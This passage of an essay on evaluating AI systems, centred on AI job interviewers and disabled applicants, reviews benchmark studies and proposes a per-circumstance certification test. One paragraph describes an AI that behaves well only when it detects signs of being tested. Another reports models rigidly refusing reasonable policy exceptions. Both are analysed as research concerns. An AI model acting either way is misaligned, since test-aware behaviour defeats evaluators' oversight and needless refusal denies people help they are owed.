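The AI interviewer that scores 98% while failing every screen-reader user is invented, so it can't show how much real averages differ from what happens to individuals. Researchers have begun to measure this in language models, mostly ones that give advice rather than interview applicants. Schwartz and Waters (2026), who promote a program of tests under realistic conditions, complain in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that a figure such as "an 11% hallucination rate" rarely comes with any indication of whom it applies to. Some recent experiments let us check how much that omission matters.

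### The same advice for two people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot suggests losing one or two pounds a week, cutting portions slightly and eating at least 1,200 calories a day. This advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The paper compares context-blind evaluation, in which the judge sees only the question and the answer, with context-aware evaluation, in which the judge also knows the user's circumstances.

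The researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance and used language models to turn the requests for advice into general questions. They chose 48 questions, six on each of eight themes, such as debt management and buying a home. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and few friends. Each profile listed 14 facts, and the researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme, 72 in all.

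GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), considering how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. It rated the answers first for a generic user and then for the users in the profiles. The conference version of the paper by Kempermann and colleagues gives these average ratings:

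| Advice and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

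For highly vulnerable users, the context-blind ratings were about two points too high in every row, at "safe" (5) instead of "somewhat unsafe" (3). They were slightly too low for users with low vulnerability, and accurate to within 0.2 points for medium-vulnerability users asking about money.

A context-blind rating can even match the average for a whole population. Suppose that 80% of the people who ask GPT-5 about their health have low vulnerability, 15% medium and 5% high. Their average context-aware rating would be

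0.80 × 5.4 + 0.15 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 3.0 ≈ 5.1

which is the same as the rating with no profile. An evaluator could report 5.1, be right about the population, and still miss that the advice was on average somewhat unsafe for one user in 20. The shares are invented, since the study did not try to represent real users in proportion.

A low rating in this experiment doesn't show that a model ignored a user's circumstances, because none of the models had been told who was asking. Employers have a similar excuse under the ADA, which requires them to accommodate only known limitations. But a dietitian who recommended cutting calories without first asking about eating disorders might well be careless, so not knowing doesn't fully excuse someone who could easily have asked.

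### What people would tell a chatbot

Real users often mention something about themselves, which might let a model adjust its advice. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question, chosen by one of two rankings. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the 14 facts by their importance for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

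The two rankings were very similar. Of the five facts that professionals thought most important, users put an average of 4.5 in their own top five for health and 3.75 for finance. If people act as they say they would, the main difficulty isn't that they withhold important facts.

Disclosing the added facts raised the ratings for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the context-blind ratings. Ratings for medium-vulnerability users improved only slightly. The gains may have been limited because the models saw at most five facts, while the judge saw all 14.

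The main weakness of both experiments is the judge, o3. The researchers read its reasoning on trial examples and revised its instructions, but they did not formally validate its ratings against those of human experts. They are somewhat reassured that the same pattern appeared for three models and two subjects. But o3 judged all six combinations, so any bias it had probably affected all of them. It might mark down almost any answer because the user is poor, ill and alone.

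The disclosure experiment provides some evidence against that. The profiles and the judge stayed the same, but the ratings for highly vulnerable users rose when the models had more facts, so o3 was responding at least partly to the answers. The judge could also be biased the other way, reacting too little to a user's profile. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites research that gave judge models altered definitions of safety. The judges changed 5% of their verdicts on average, but applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%. The direction of Kempermann and colleagues' result is therefore more trustworthy than its size, as they acknowledge.

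The developers of all three models have since released newer ones, but the problem remains. *HelpBench* (2026) tested leading models on requests for advice about privacy, safety and security. Most of the advice was good, but one response in ten was potentially problematic or harmful, often because the model had not taken the user's context into account. *HelpBench* doesn't compare ratings of the same answer with and without a profile, so it is not a replication.

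*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) comes closer to one and applies context-aware judging to real conversations from four countries in the Global South. A language model reads everything a user has written and extracts the lasting facts, such as chronic conditions, family situation and finances. A judge then scores ChatGPT's answers again using this profile. Because the profile contains only what the user revealed, a low score is evidence that ChatGPT had the relevant facts and failed to use them, provided that the user had mentioned them before the answer and ChatGPT could still see them.

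### Questions that mention a disability

An evaluator can also change the question and keep the judge's standard the same. For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) wrote 234 neutral questions, such as how parents can support children's education at home, and nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability, such as "children with vision impairments". They put all 2,340 questions to 21 models. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the neutral one.

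This happened in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. Across all 21 models, the share ranged from 23% to 57%. It was highest for questions about speech impairments, at 48%, compared with roughly 37% for questions about vision. Models made some basic mistakes, such as recommending captions and sign-language interpreters to people who couldn't see, and a screen reader to people who couldn't hear. One model suggested a nonexistent credit card program for people with mental health conditions.

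These percentages are hard to interpret because the measure counts declines and ignores improvements. Suppose the disability version of a question gets a worse answer 40% of the time, a better one 40% of the time, and an equally good one otherwise. The measure would be 40%, even though mentioning a disability made no difference on average. Panda and colleagues did find a significant fall in the average for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about visual impairment, so random variation can't explain all the declines. The disability versions may also be harder because they require specialized knowledge. That possibility matters when deciding whether a model is prejudiced, but it matters less to the parent of a blind child, who gets a worse answer whatever the cause. A benchmark made up only of neutral questions would not reveal that the parent's answer was worse.

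Unlike Kempermann and colleagues, Panda and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings. The judge and the human raters ranked the answers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be an identical order. But this check is only as good as the human ratings, and people don't always agree on what counts as a bad answer.

### When the labelers disagree

Evaluators can score an interviewer at 98% only if they can mark each interview as fair or unfair. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) show in *DisaBench* how difficult such marking can be. They held workshops with more than 100 disabled people and, with the help of disabled contributors, defined 12 kinds of harm that a language model might do. They wrote 175 prompts and put them to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which produced 525 responses. Some prompts invited prejudice, while others were everyday questions, such as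 how a blind person can cook an egg.

Four evaluators with personal experience of disability did the labeling, and two of them independently marked each response as harmful or safe. They disagreed about 143 responses, or 27.2%. Agreement on the other 72.8% may sound good, but two people who mark most responses as safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

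A kappa of 0 means that the labelers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. If chance alone would produce 61% agreement, 72.8% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.3. The average kappa in DisaBench was 0.31, with values from 0.10 to 0.72.

The labelers agreed most about physical danger and stereotyping. Agreement was lower for pity (kappa = 0.09), which includes treating disabled people as inspiring for doing ordinary things, and for ignoring a disability where it was relevant (kappa = 0.18). The labelers also tended to give the highest ratings to the harms closest to their own experience.

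The overall harm rate depended heavily on how the disputes were settled. Both labelers considered 67 responses harmful. A fifth person, who had experience testing AI systems but no experience of disability, judged 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful, which made the rate 23.6%. Counting every disputed response as safe would have given 12.8%, and counting every one as harmful, 40%.

A single correct label makes sense for a response that tells a blind person to touch a hot pan. But one person with low vision might find an encouraging remark patronizing and another might find it kind, without either being mistaken. A majority label would show which reaction was more common among the labelers, not how the remark affected the person who received it. Some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness, which is hard to rule out with two labels per response. Kim and colleagues argue that vague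 instructions can't fully explain the disagreement, because the same instructions produced much better agreement about physical harm.

The averages were still useful for comparing models. Phi-4 had the lowest harm rate, followed by Grok-3 and then Llama 4 Maverick, and the order was the same whether the researchers included or excluded the disputed responses. A buyer could have chosen the least harmful of the three without settling the disputes. The average was less informative about particular users. The overall harm rate was 23.6%, but the rate was 37.3% for prompts about vision and 17.5% for those about neurodiversity and learning. These group rates are based on small numbers of prompts.

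### Gains and losses that cancel out

The facts in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles should affect a chatbot's advice, but people also give chatbots plenty of text that shouldn't, such as a long story before the question or an earlier conversation about something else. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested the effect of irrelevant text by putting about 21,000 characters of meaningless, randomly generated words before questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it.

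For each question *i*, they calculated

Δ(*i*) = accuracy with the extra text − accuracy without it

The average Δ across all questions is the change in the benchmark score. The researchers also averaged the size of the changes, whether gains or losses, and calculated the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

Suppose the extra text lowers accuracy by 20 points on a tenth of the questions, raises it by 20 points on another tenth, and doesn't affect the rest. The benchmark score stays the same, but the average size of the changes is 4 points, and the worst-affected tenth loses 20. GPT-4.1 had nearly the same figures on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Its score changed by 0.0 points, the average size of the changes was 4.3 points, and the worst-affected tenth lost 19.7.

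Picking out the worst-affected tenth after the fact captures some losses that are due to chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated how large these losses would be if the extra text had no effect, and subtracted them. The remaining losses varied widely. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without extra reasoning. Its overall scores moved by less than a point on all four benchmarks, and its worst-affected tenth lost between 4.3 and 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3 lost only 3 points overall on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth.

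An evaluator would struggle to predict which questions these are. A question that became harder for one model was no more likely than any other to become harder for another model, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero. Answers that a model was already unsure of tended to change more, but its uncertainty barely predicted whether they would get better or worse.

Giving models more time to reason reduced the losses. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, the loss in the worst-affected tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. But newer models still did much worse on some questions, even with a lot of reasoning.

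The experiment measures results by question, so it doesn't show that the same users lose every time. Over a year of using a chatbot, someone's gains and losses might roughly cancel, as they do in the benchmark score. They are much less likely to cancel for an applicant whose result depends on a few answers in one interview.

The changes don't always cancel out in the average. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that adding irrelevant text generally made them less accurate. In most settings, it also made them answer "yes" less often. An evaluator who compared average scores with and without the text would notice a shift like this. Reynolds raises another difficulty with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Even irrelevant text makes the conversation longer and moves the question, so it may not be as neutral as it seems.

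Average scores can also hide the errors of the judge models that many evaluators rely on. Reynolds labeled 54 model responses (36 full successes, 11 partial successes and seven failures), then had three judge models label them as well. The judge that agreed with Reynolds most often, at 77.8%, never used the "partial" label. A judge that labeled every response a full success would have agreed 66.7% of the time. The test was small, and Reynolds had written both the tasks and the labels. But it shows how a judge can score best overall while missing every case in one category, and partial success may be the category that matters most to someone who got only half of the help she needed.

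### Facts that someone has already prepared

Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that language models' results on legal benchmarks don't support the hope that AI will help people who can't afford a lawyer. Legal experts have usually picked out the relevant facts in a benchmark question and put them in a sensible order, which is much of a lawyer's work. A person without a lawyer needs to know how well a model works from her own account, but the score shows roughly the best the model can do.

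A benchmark question might describe a blind applicant whose interview page froze because it didn't work with her screen reader, and who told the software vendor but got no reply. The question asks whether the employer may have failed to accommodate her, and a model that knows the ADA can answer it. Dana, writing for herself, might say only that she did badly in an AI interview and wonders whether she can take it again. She may not realize that the screen reader, the frozen page or her report to the vendor matters, and the model can learn about them only by asking what went wrong. But a model that never asks a question can get full marks on the benchmark, because the benchmark's questions already include the facts it needs.

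People without legal training seem to have trouble presenting their own cases. Lou and Shin cite an experiment with a mock online court, in which lawyers and lay people drafted claims from the same facts. The lay people were less effective at reporting the details that mattered. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the lay people's claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both directions. Lou and Shin also cite research in which models given incomplete requests filled the gap with an assumption and answered without mentioning it in 41.1% of cases.

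Lou and Shin gave GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark drawn from law school exams. They added typing errors to some versions of the questions and sentences about beautiful scenery to others. Accuracy generally fell. The models' ranking also changed, unlike in DisaBench, although with 100 questions and three models this could easily be chance. The models were small and are now well out of date. Every fact they needed was still in the text, so the experiment tests whether a model can find facts in a messy message, not whether it can get them from a person who hasn't mentioned them.

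The argument about how benchmarks work doesn't depend on this experiment, and it is the stronger part of the paper. Under this argument, benchmarks still have a legitimate use. A lawyer who has already interviewed her client and sorted out the facts can learn a good deal from a model's score, because she will ask the model questions much like the ones in the test.

### Behavior outside the tests

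*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a separate limit that applies even when an evaluator has the right facts about every user. Two AI interviewers could behave identically in every test conversation, even though one always gives extra time to applicants who ask for it and the other does so only when it detects signs of a test, such as standard phrasing. Both systems have the same probability of producing any given set of test results, so no analysis of the results can show which one the evaluator has, and repeating the same tests won't help. The proof assumes that the tests are finite, that a system can respond to clues that it is being tested, and that two such systems exist which differ only outside the tests. The result depends most on the last assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional. Behavioral tests can still find failures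 and show how a system performs in the situations they cover. Santos-Grueiro also proves that the less information a system has about whether it is in a test, the less its behavior can differ between testing and use. An evaluator therefore has better grounds for relying on the results if the system has difficulty telling test conversations from real ones.

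## What an evaluation would need instead

Nobody can know before an interview what Dana will need, but an evaluator can find out what the interviewer does when an applicant needs something, including whether it asks about the need and whether anyone helps. On this view, a certifier should approve a system based on how it handles each person, and an employer should answer Dana's complaint with the record of her own interview.

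### A right to be the exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022) make the main argument for this view in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. They argue that an employer, bank or judge using a rule learned from data should not presume that it fits the person being judged, however accurate the rule is. Before using the rule against someone, the decision-maker must take care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. This requires more care when the decision could do the person more harm.

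Their legal model is sentencing in death penalty cases. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because courts must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing such a serious punishment. Mandatory minimum sentences still apply to many lesser crimes.

Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to weigh harm, individualization and uncertainty. A rule is more individualized when it uses more information about the person, so a lending rule that uses an applicant's age, address and occupation is more individualized than one that uses only age and address. The uncertainty that remains comes partly from ignorance, which learning more about the person can reduce, and partly from events that nobody can foresee, such as whether a student will find a good tutor after a college admits her. In their most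 extreme example, an official must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because the child might one day commit murder. Even if the official knew everything that can be known at birth, confinement would still be unjustified, because the harm would be so great and so much would remain uncertain.

An applicant who invokes the right doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right every time, even when the sentence happened to be correct. A decision-maker who took proper care might make a mistake without violating it. This makes the right similar to a duty of individual assessment, which concerns how someone decides.

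Cen and Raghavan borrow the three stages of a disparate-impact case to resolve disputes. The applicant first shows that the employer neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The employer may reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or hurt other people disproportionately. The applicant can then propose a procedure that avoids both problems. An employer could not rebut the applicant's first showing by relying on its average accuracy.

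Cen and Raghavan propose the right without settling its hardest quantities, which are a scale of harm and how certain a decision-maker must be at each point on it. They were also writing about rules with fixed inputs, which can't use a fact that was absent from the training data. For example, a scoring formula with no field for children can't take into account that a defendant has them, as a judge could. An interviewer built on a language model can at least receive such a fact, because Dana can type anything she likes. An evaluator has to test whether the interviewer asks about her circumstances and what it does with the answer.

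### Stating the duty and asking the question

Before writing any test cases, the evaluator has to say which duty they test. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices involved in designing a system to comply with the law, including jurisdiction, area of law, method of interpretation and level of assurance. These choices can change how a response is marked. For example, a British bank may have breached its duty to anticipate barriers even if a customer never mentions her stammer, whereas a US employer is responsible only for an applicant's known limitations.

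The evaluator also has to name the judges. Employment lawyers can say what the law required, but a person who uses a screen reader is a better judge of whether the replacement page worked. *DisaBench* gave its disabled contributors real authority over the test by letting them veto any proposed category of harm that they didn't recognize as meaningful, even if it was easy to measure. People who use a technology can also write cases that others would miss, such as speech-recognition software that makes more mistakes late in the day when its user is tired. However, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites evidence that people who deliberately provoke a system into failing can find it taxing and feel that they are the ones under evaluation.

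Current systems seldom ask people what they need. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who left some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said and the rest had nothing to do with the user's requirements. An evaluator should therefore count only questions that could reveal the missing fact.

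A model may notice that something is missing and still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can detect ambiguity to some extent but rarely ask about it, and that giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask. An AI interviewer given Dana's application and the job description may likewise notice a gap and not ask about it. *LexPilot* (2026), which tested models on legal consultations with lay people in China, separated noticing from asking by instructing models to ask a question and then judging whether the question was good. An evaluator could run the AI interviewer with and without such an instruction. If it asks good questions only when told to, the developer may be able to fix the problem by changing the interviewer's instructions.

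*When and What to Ask* (2026) requires an assistant to resolve every item on a list written for the scenario before it gives a final answer. The evaluator could mark the conversations the same way. In Dana's interview, one item would be the reason for a long silence, and the interviewer would fail if it scored the silence without finding out what had caused it.

Simulated applicants make such tests inexpensive, but their answers can include invented facts. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Evaluators should use real people for at least some cases, especially when they need to know whether an adjustment worked.

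### Changing one fact

Suppose two applicants say nothing for 20 seconds after a question. One is waiting for her screen reader to finish reading it aloud, and the other has no answer. A tester can check whether the interviewer responds differently to them, as it should. A tester can also change something irrelevant, such as which browser an applicant prefers, and check that the interviewer's response stays the same. Both kinds of pair are necessary, because a system that gave extra time to everyone who mentioned anything personal would pass the first kind.

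Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) built a test on this principle, *ContextAdapt*. They gave 12 language models 107 dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. On average, the models recommended the professionally appropriate action 95.9% of the time. In a separate set of 144 scenarios, the researchers varied details that left the professional rule unchanged, such as how much was at stake. Average scores were 93.7% when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. But on medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 100% at high stakes to 8.8% at low stakes, although a doctor's duty to be candid was the same in both versions. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30.0% at high stakes. Changing one detail can therefore expose failures that the averages hide. Both models are older, so we can't infer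 from these figures how a current interviewer would behave.

The scores depend on the judges and the answer key. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi took the correct answers from 24 professional and regulatory documents, but no doctor, lawyer or other professional independently checked them. Three language models marked the responses, and one 78-point difference between high and low stakes disappeared when the researchers used only one judge's marks. The models' explanations are also weak evidence of why they acted as they did. Only 46.1% of responses cited the right professional framework, and even a correct explanation may not describe what produced the answer. An evaluator learns more by changing the fact and watching what the interviewer does.

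### Repeated trials and the worst result

Running the same case many times helps distinguish bad luck from a problem that will recur. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave AI agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts and completed 46.89% of the tasks on all 20. With a 58% chance on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and much worse on the rest. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time, so its failures were spread over many more tasks.

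If the interviewer fails every time it meets someone in Dana's situation, she can complain that the developer could have discovered the problem before release. If it fails her on one run but would have served her well on the next, her complaint is that she lost an opportunity by chance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the relevant property outcome consistency and warns that inconsistent approvals and denials undermine users' trust.

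The evaluator should publish the result for each circumstance, with the worst ones as prominent as the mean. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Otherwise, a certifier who sees that the interviewer did well on everything except screen readers may decide that screen readers matter less.

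### Someone who can say yes

An AI interviewer might understand what Dana needs and still tell her that the time limit is fixed. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) asked language models and 303 people whether to make exceptions to policies, such as a price limit that a purchase would exceed by a few dollars. In the vast majority of cases, the models refused significantly more often than the people did. Those models are now out of date, but anyone testing an AI interviewer should check for the same rigidity.

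Some requests would change what the interview measures, which is a good reason not to let software grant every request. The software has to pass the ones it can't grant to someone with the authority to decide, and the test should include that person. If the software forwards Dana's message correctly but no recruiter reads it until the vacancy has closed, the employer has failed her, and a test of the software alone would record a success.

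After the decision, Dana needs a record she can use. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving a person information they can use to demand that someone revoke a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) adds that the person should be able to supply further information to support their case. This matters for Dana because the company's record may show a silence but not the frozen page.

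*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a decision record should answer. They cover what someone claimed, why the matter was not already settled, what evidence the decision used, who or what decided, and under which rule. They also cover the result and how long it holds, what it does not establish, what it depends on, whether anyone can reproduce the decision, and where to challenge it. For Dana, the record should contain her request, the page's error log, the name of whoever refused or granted the change, and an address for appeals.

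Existing records often leave out information that someone challenging a decision would want. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms issued under European law to explain restrictions on content or accounts. The free text in only two of them addressed why the matter had been unsettled, what the decision depended on, whether anyone could reproduce it, or how to challenge it. The sample was small, and a language model coded it, with Brandes checking the results.

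Complaints after release can reveal needs that nobody thought to test. The company should log each complaint with the circumstance and the outcome, turn it into a new test case, and report the results by circumstance. Few complaints would be only weak evidence that the system works well, since an applicant may blame herself for a poor interview. The company should also contact some applicants who didn't complain, particularly those whose recordings contain long silences or abandoned answers.

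### Two proposals for examining one decision

Researchers have recently proposed ways to check a single decision after an algorithm has made it. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, changes an applicant's recorded sex, race or age to that of an advantaged group and scores the application again. If *s*(*x*) is the original score and *s*(*x*′) the score after the change, the audit calculates

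Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)

and flags the decision if the change moves the applicant across the threshold for advancing. In one case, an applicant whom the scorer had rejected with 28.1 points would have advanced with 66.3.

Barach tested the method on census records and on data about defendants, using scoring programs trained for the study instead of a live hiring system. In the census data, 8.0% of decisions flipped when the protected facts changed, and 0.9% were rejections that would have become acceptances. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest Δ caught 55% of those harmful rejections, compared with 6% when the same share was chosen by group membership. But the audit already finds these rejections when it rescores each application, so an employer could review just that 0.9% and catch them all. The experiment shows that the audit is useful for finding decisions that depended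 on recorded facts about sex, race or age, but that the ranking adds little.

The method would probably miss Dana's problem. Her complaint is that the page produced a recording with long silences. Even if the employer had noted her disability and the auditor changed the entry to "none", the recording would still contain those silences and get the same low score.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting the affected person choose which inputs to change. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, she could ask to use a test version of the system, submit up to 50 altered inputs, and compare the results. If the results differed enough, the company would have to justify the difference. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71. Dana could submit her transcript with the silences removed.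 If her score rose sharply, she would have evidence that the frozen page was the reason she didn't get the job.

Stewart has proposed this right but not tested it. The supporting evidence comes from 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the disputes that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had access to evidence about the system and in one of 11 when they didn't. Stewart accepts that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong claim may help someone win access as well as the case itself. One person coded all the disputes. The stronger argument is the procedural one that a person should not lose merely because the company holds all the evidence.

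The limit of 50 queries also suits a scoring formula better than a language model, whose answer may vary from run to run. If Dana ran her original transcript 25 times and the altered one 25 times, she could not reliably distinguish a 40% chance of a recommendation from a 60% chance. She might also need help designing the test. Stewart recommends publicly funded testing services and standard sets of alterations, and points out that trained professionals usually carry out tests for housing discrimination.

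### A test with forty circumstances

Suppose an evaluator and a group of disabled applicants list 40 circumstances that could affect an AI interview. The list includes using a screen reader, having a stammer, and needing breaks, along with combinations such as low vision with a tremor. For each circumstance they write 25 different cases. Each case consists of two interviews that differ in one fact, and it is clean only if both go right. Three of the cases for screen readers might look like this:

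| Applicant with a screen reader | Matched applicant | Clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the software at the start | Mentions a second monitor | She gets a version of the page that works; his interview stays the same |
| Is silent while the software reads the question | Is silent because he has no answer | The interviewer asks both of them why, and counts only his silence |
| Reports that the page has frozen | Reports that the page is slow but usable | A recruiter calls her in time to save the interview; he carries on |

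The 1,000 cases require 2,000 interviews, or 1,000 hours if each takes half an hour. Some testers should apply through the ordinary website without identifying themselves, so that the test is hard for the interviewer and the recruiters to detect. The evaluator should also keep some of the 40 circumstances secret from the developer until the test, to check whether the interviewer can handle needs it wasn't tuned for.

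Suppose every case is clean. By the exact formula behind the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for any one circumstance is

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%

A single failure among the 25 would raise the limit to about 18%. To bring it below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 clean cases for each circumstance, or 11,960 cases and about 12,000 hours of interviews in total. This would give 95% confidence in each limit separately. For 95% confidence that all 40 limits hold at once, the evaluator would need 666 clean cases for each circumstance, or 26,640 in total. Repeated runs of one script don't count as separate cases, but they show how consistent the interviewer is, and the evaluator should report them separately.

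The same 1,000 clean cases put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the average failure rate across the 40 circumstances. A seller would prefer to advertise that figure. Though accurate, it is compatible with a failure rate of 11% for people who use screen readers, as long as the interviewer does very well with nearly everyone else.

The evaluator can learn something about untested needs by drawing the 40 circumstances at random from a much longer list. If the interviewer passes on all 40, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would fail the same test on no more than about 7% of the full list. That is evidence that the interviewer's way of handling people also works in cases its developer didn't prepare for, although the result doesn't cover needs missing from the list.

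### What the certificate could say

A certificate based on this test could truthfully read as follows:

> Evaluators tested version 4.2 of this interviewer, together with the recruiters who answer its referrals, in 1,000 pairs of interviews, 25 for each of 40 listed circumstances. Disabled people helped write the cases and judged whether each adjustment worked. Every pair met the published standard. For any one listed circumstance, the failure rate under test conditions is at most 11.3%, with 95% confidence. This result applies only to version 4.2 and only where a recruiter answers referrals within ten minutes. It does not cover unlisted circumstances, and it does not show that any particular applicant received the interview an employer owed her. Employers who use this certificate must keep a record of each interview and give the applicant a copy if she asks.

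Buyers may find this less attractive than a seal. Judd and McGregor warn in *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels* that a single seal could encourage blind trust, and they propose labels whose content varies with the user's circumstances. Their work is still in progress, and they don't report whether people understand such labels. An online label for the interviewer could let an employer look up "screen reader" and see the 25 results, the software versions in the test, and any complaints since.

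### Is this only another statistic?

Defenders of population evidence can correctly object that 1,000 clean pairs are still a sample, so a certifier who relies on them is predicting the next interview from other people's interviews. Every evaluation before release has this limit. Dana could not learn what happened in her own interview from either the certificate or the 98% score.

The record of Dana's interview can show whether a recruiter called her. If no one had called, the call log would have no entry, but the certificate would be the same. Schauer's point about witnesses also applies to the log, because people trust it partly from general experience of how often logs are right. But someone can investigate doubts about the log. Dana can produce her phone, and an engineer can check the server's clock. The purpose of testing the procedure is to find out in advance whether such a record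 will exist and whether someone will act on a problem in time.

Individual attention takes time, and employers usually buy an AI interviewer to save time. Cen and Raghavan argue that the attention should be proportionate to the stakes, so a wrong film recommendation needs hardly any thought about exceptions, while a lost job deserves a good deal more. Most applicants also need only a short question at the start. Stewart estimates that about 4% of Americans with active credit files dispute an entry each year. If 4% of 10,000 applicants needed half an hour of a recruiter's time, the total would be 200 hours, compared with 5,000 for recruiters to interview everyone. The 4% figure is only a rough guide, because asking for an adjustment is easier than disputing a credit record and more people might do it, but even at 20% the recruiters would need only 1,000 hours.

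The cost of testing is harder to dismiss, because a small developer may be unable to pay for 12,000 hours of interviews, and requiring them might leave the market to a few large companies. Evaluators can reduce the cost by sharing cases and testing common components, such as the web page, separately. They can also accept the weaker 11% limit and disclose that they did.

Asking about someone's circumstances can intrude on their privacy. *The Severance Problem* (2026) tests a checklist of personal context that an assistant might be missing. It acknowledges that someone could use the checklist to collect more information about users, and recommends obtaining explicit consent. Job interviews need stricter limits because applicants may feel unable to refuse a question, and US law generally forbids employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer.

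The interviewer can usually avoid learning the diagnosis. It can ask everyone whether they would like a different format, more time or a telephone call, and Dana can choose the call without saying why. If a recruiter needs to know more, the answer should go into a file that the scoring program can't read. An evaluator can check this with another pair of cases, in which two applicants give the same answers but only one has disclosed a condition. Their ratings should match. These precautions won't satisfy everyone, since even a request for more time reveals something, but they let applicants decide how much to disclose.

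### When a procedure is empty

A company could follow every step without helping anyone. The interviewer might ask each applicant whether she needs anything, thank her for the answer, and continue as before. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI. These repeatedly call for evidence about how often AI tools make mistakes in legal work, but because that evidence doesn't exist, they prescribe training, checklists and human review instead. Williams also describes a law firm where a lawyer filed documents with invented material despite a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently.

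This is a serious objection to certifying procedures, and it explains why the test above counts a case as clean only if the adjustment works. A checklist can confirm that the interviewer offered Dana a telephone call, but only a trial can show that a recruiter calls and can conduct the interview. An evaluation also needs to measure human review. Williams points out that a reviewer can spot an error on the page, such as an invented citation, more easily than an omission, because nothing in the document points to what is missing. A recruiter who reviews Dana's interview has the same difficulty if the file omits her message about the frozen page.

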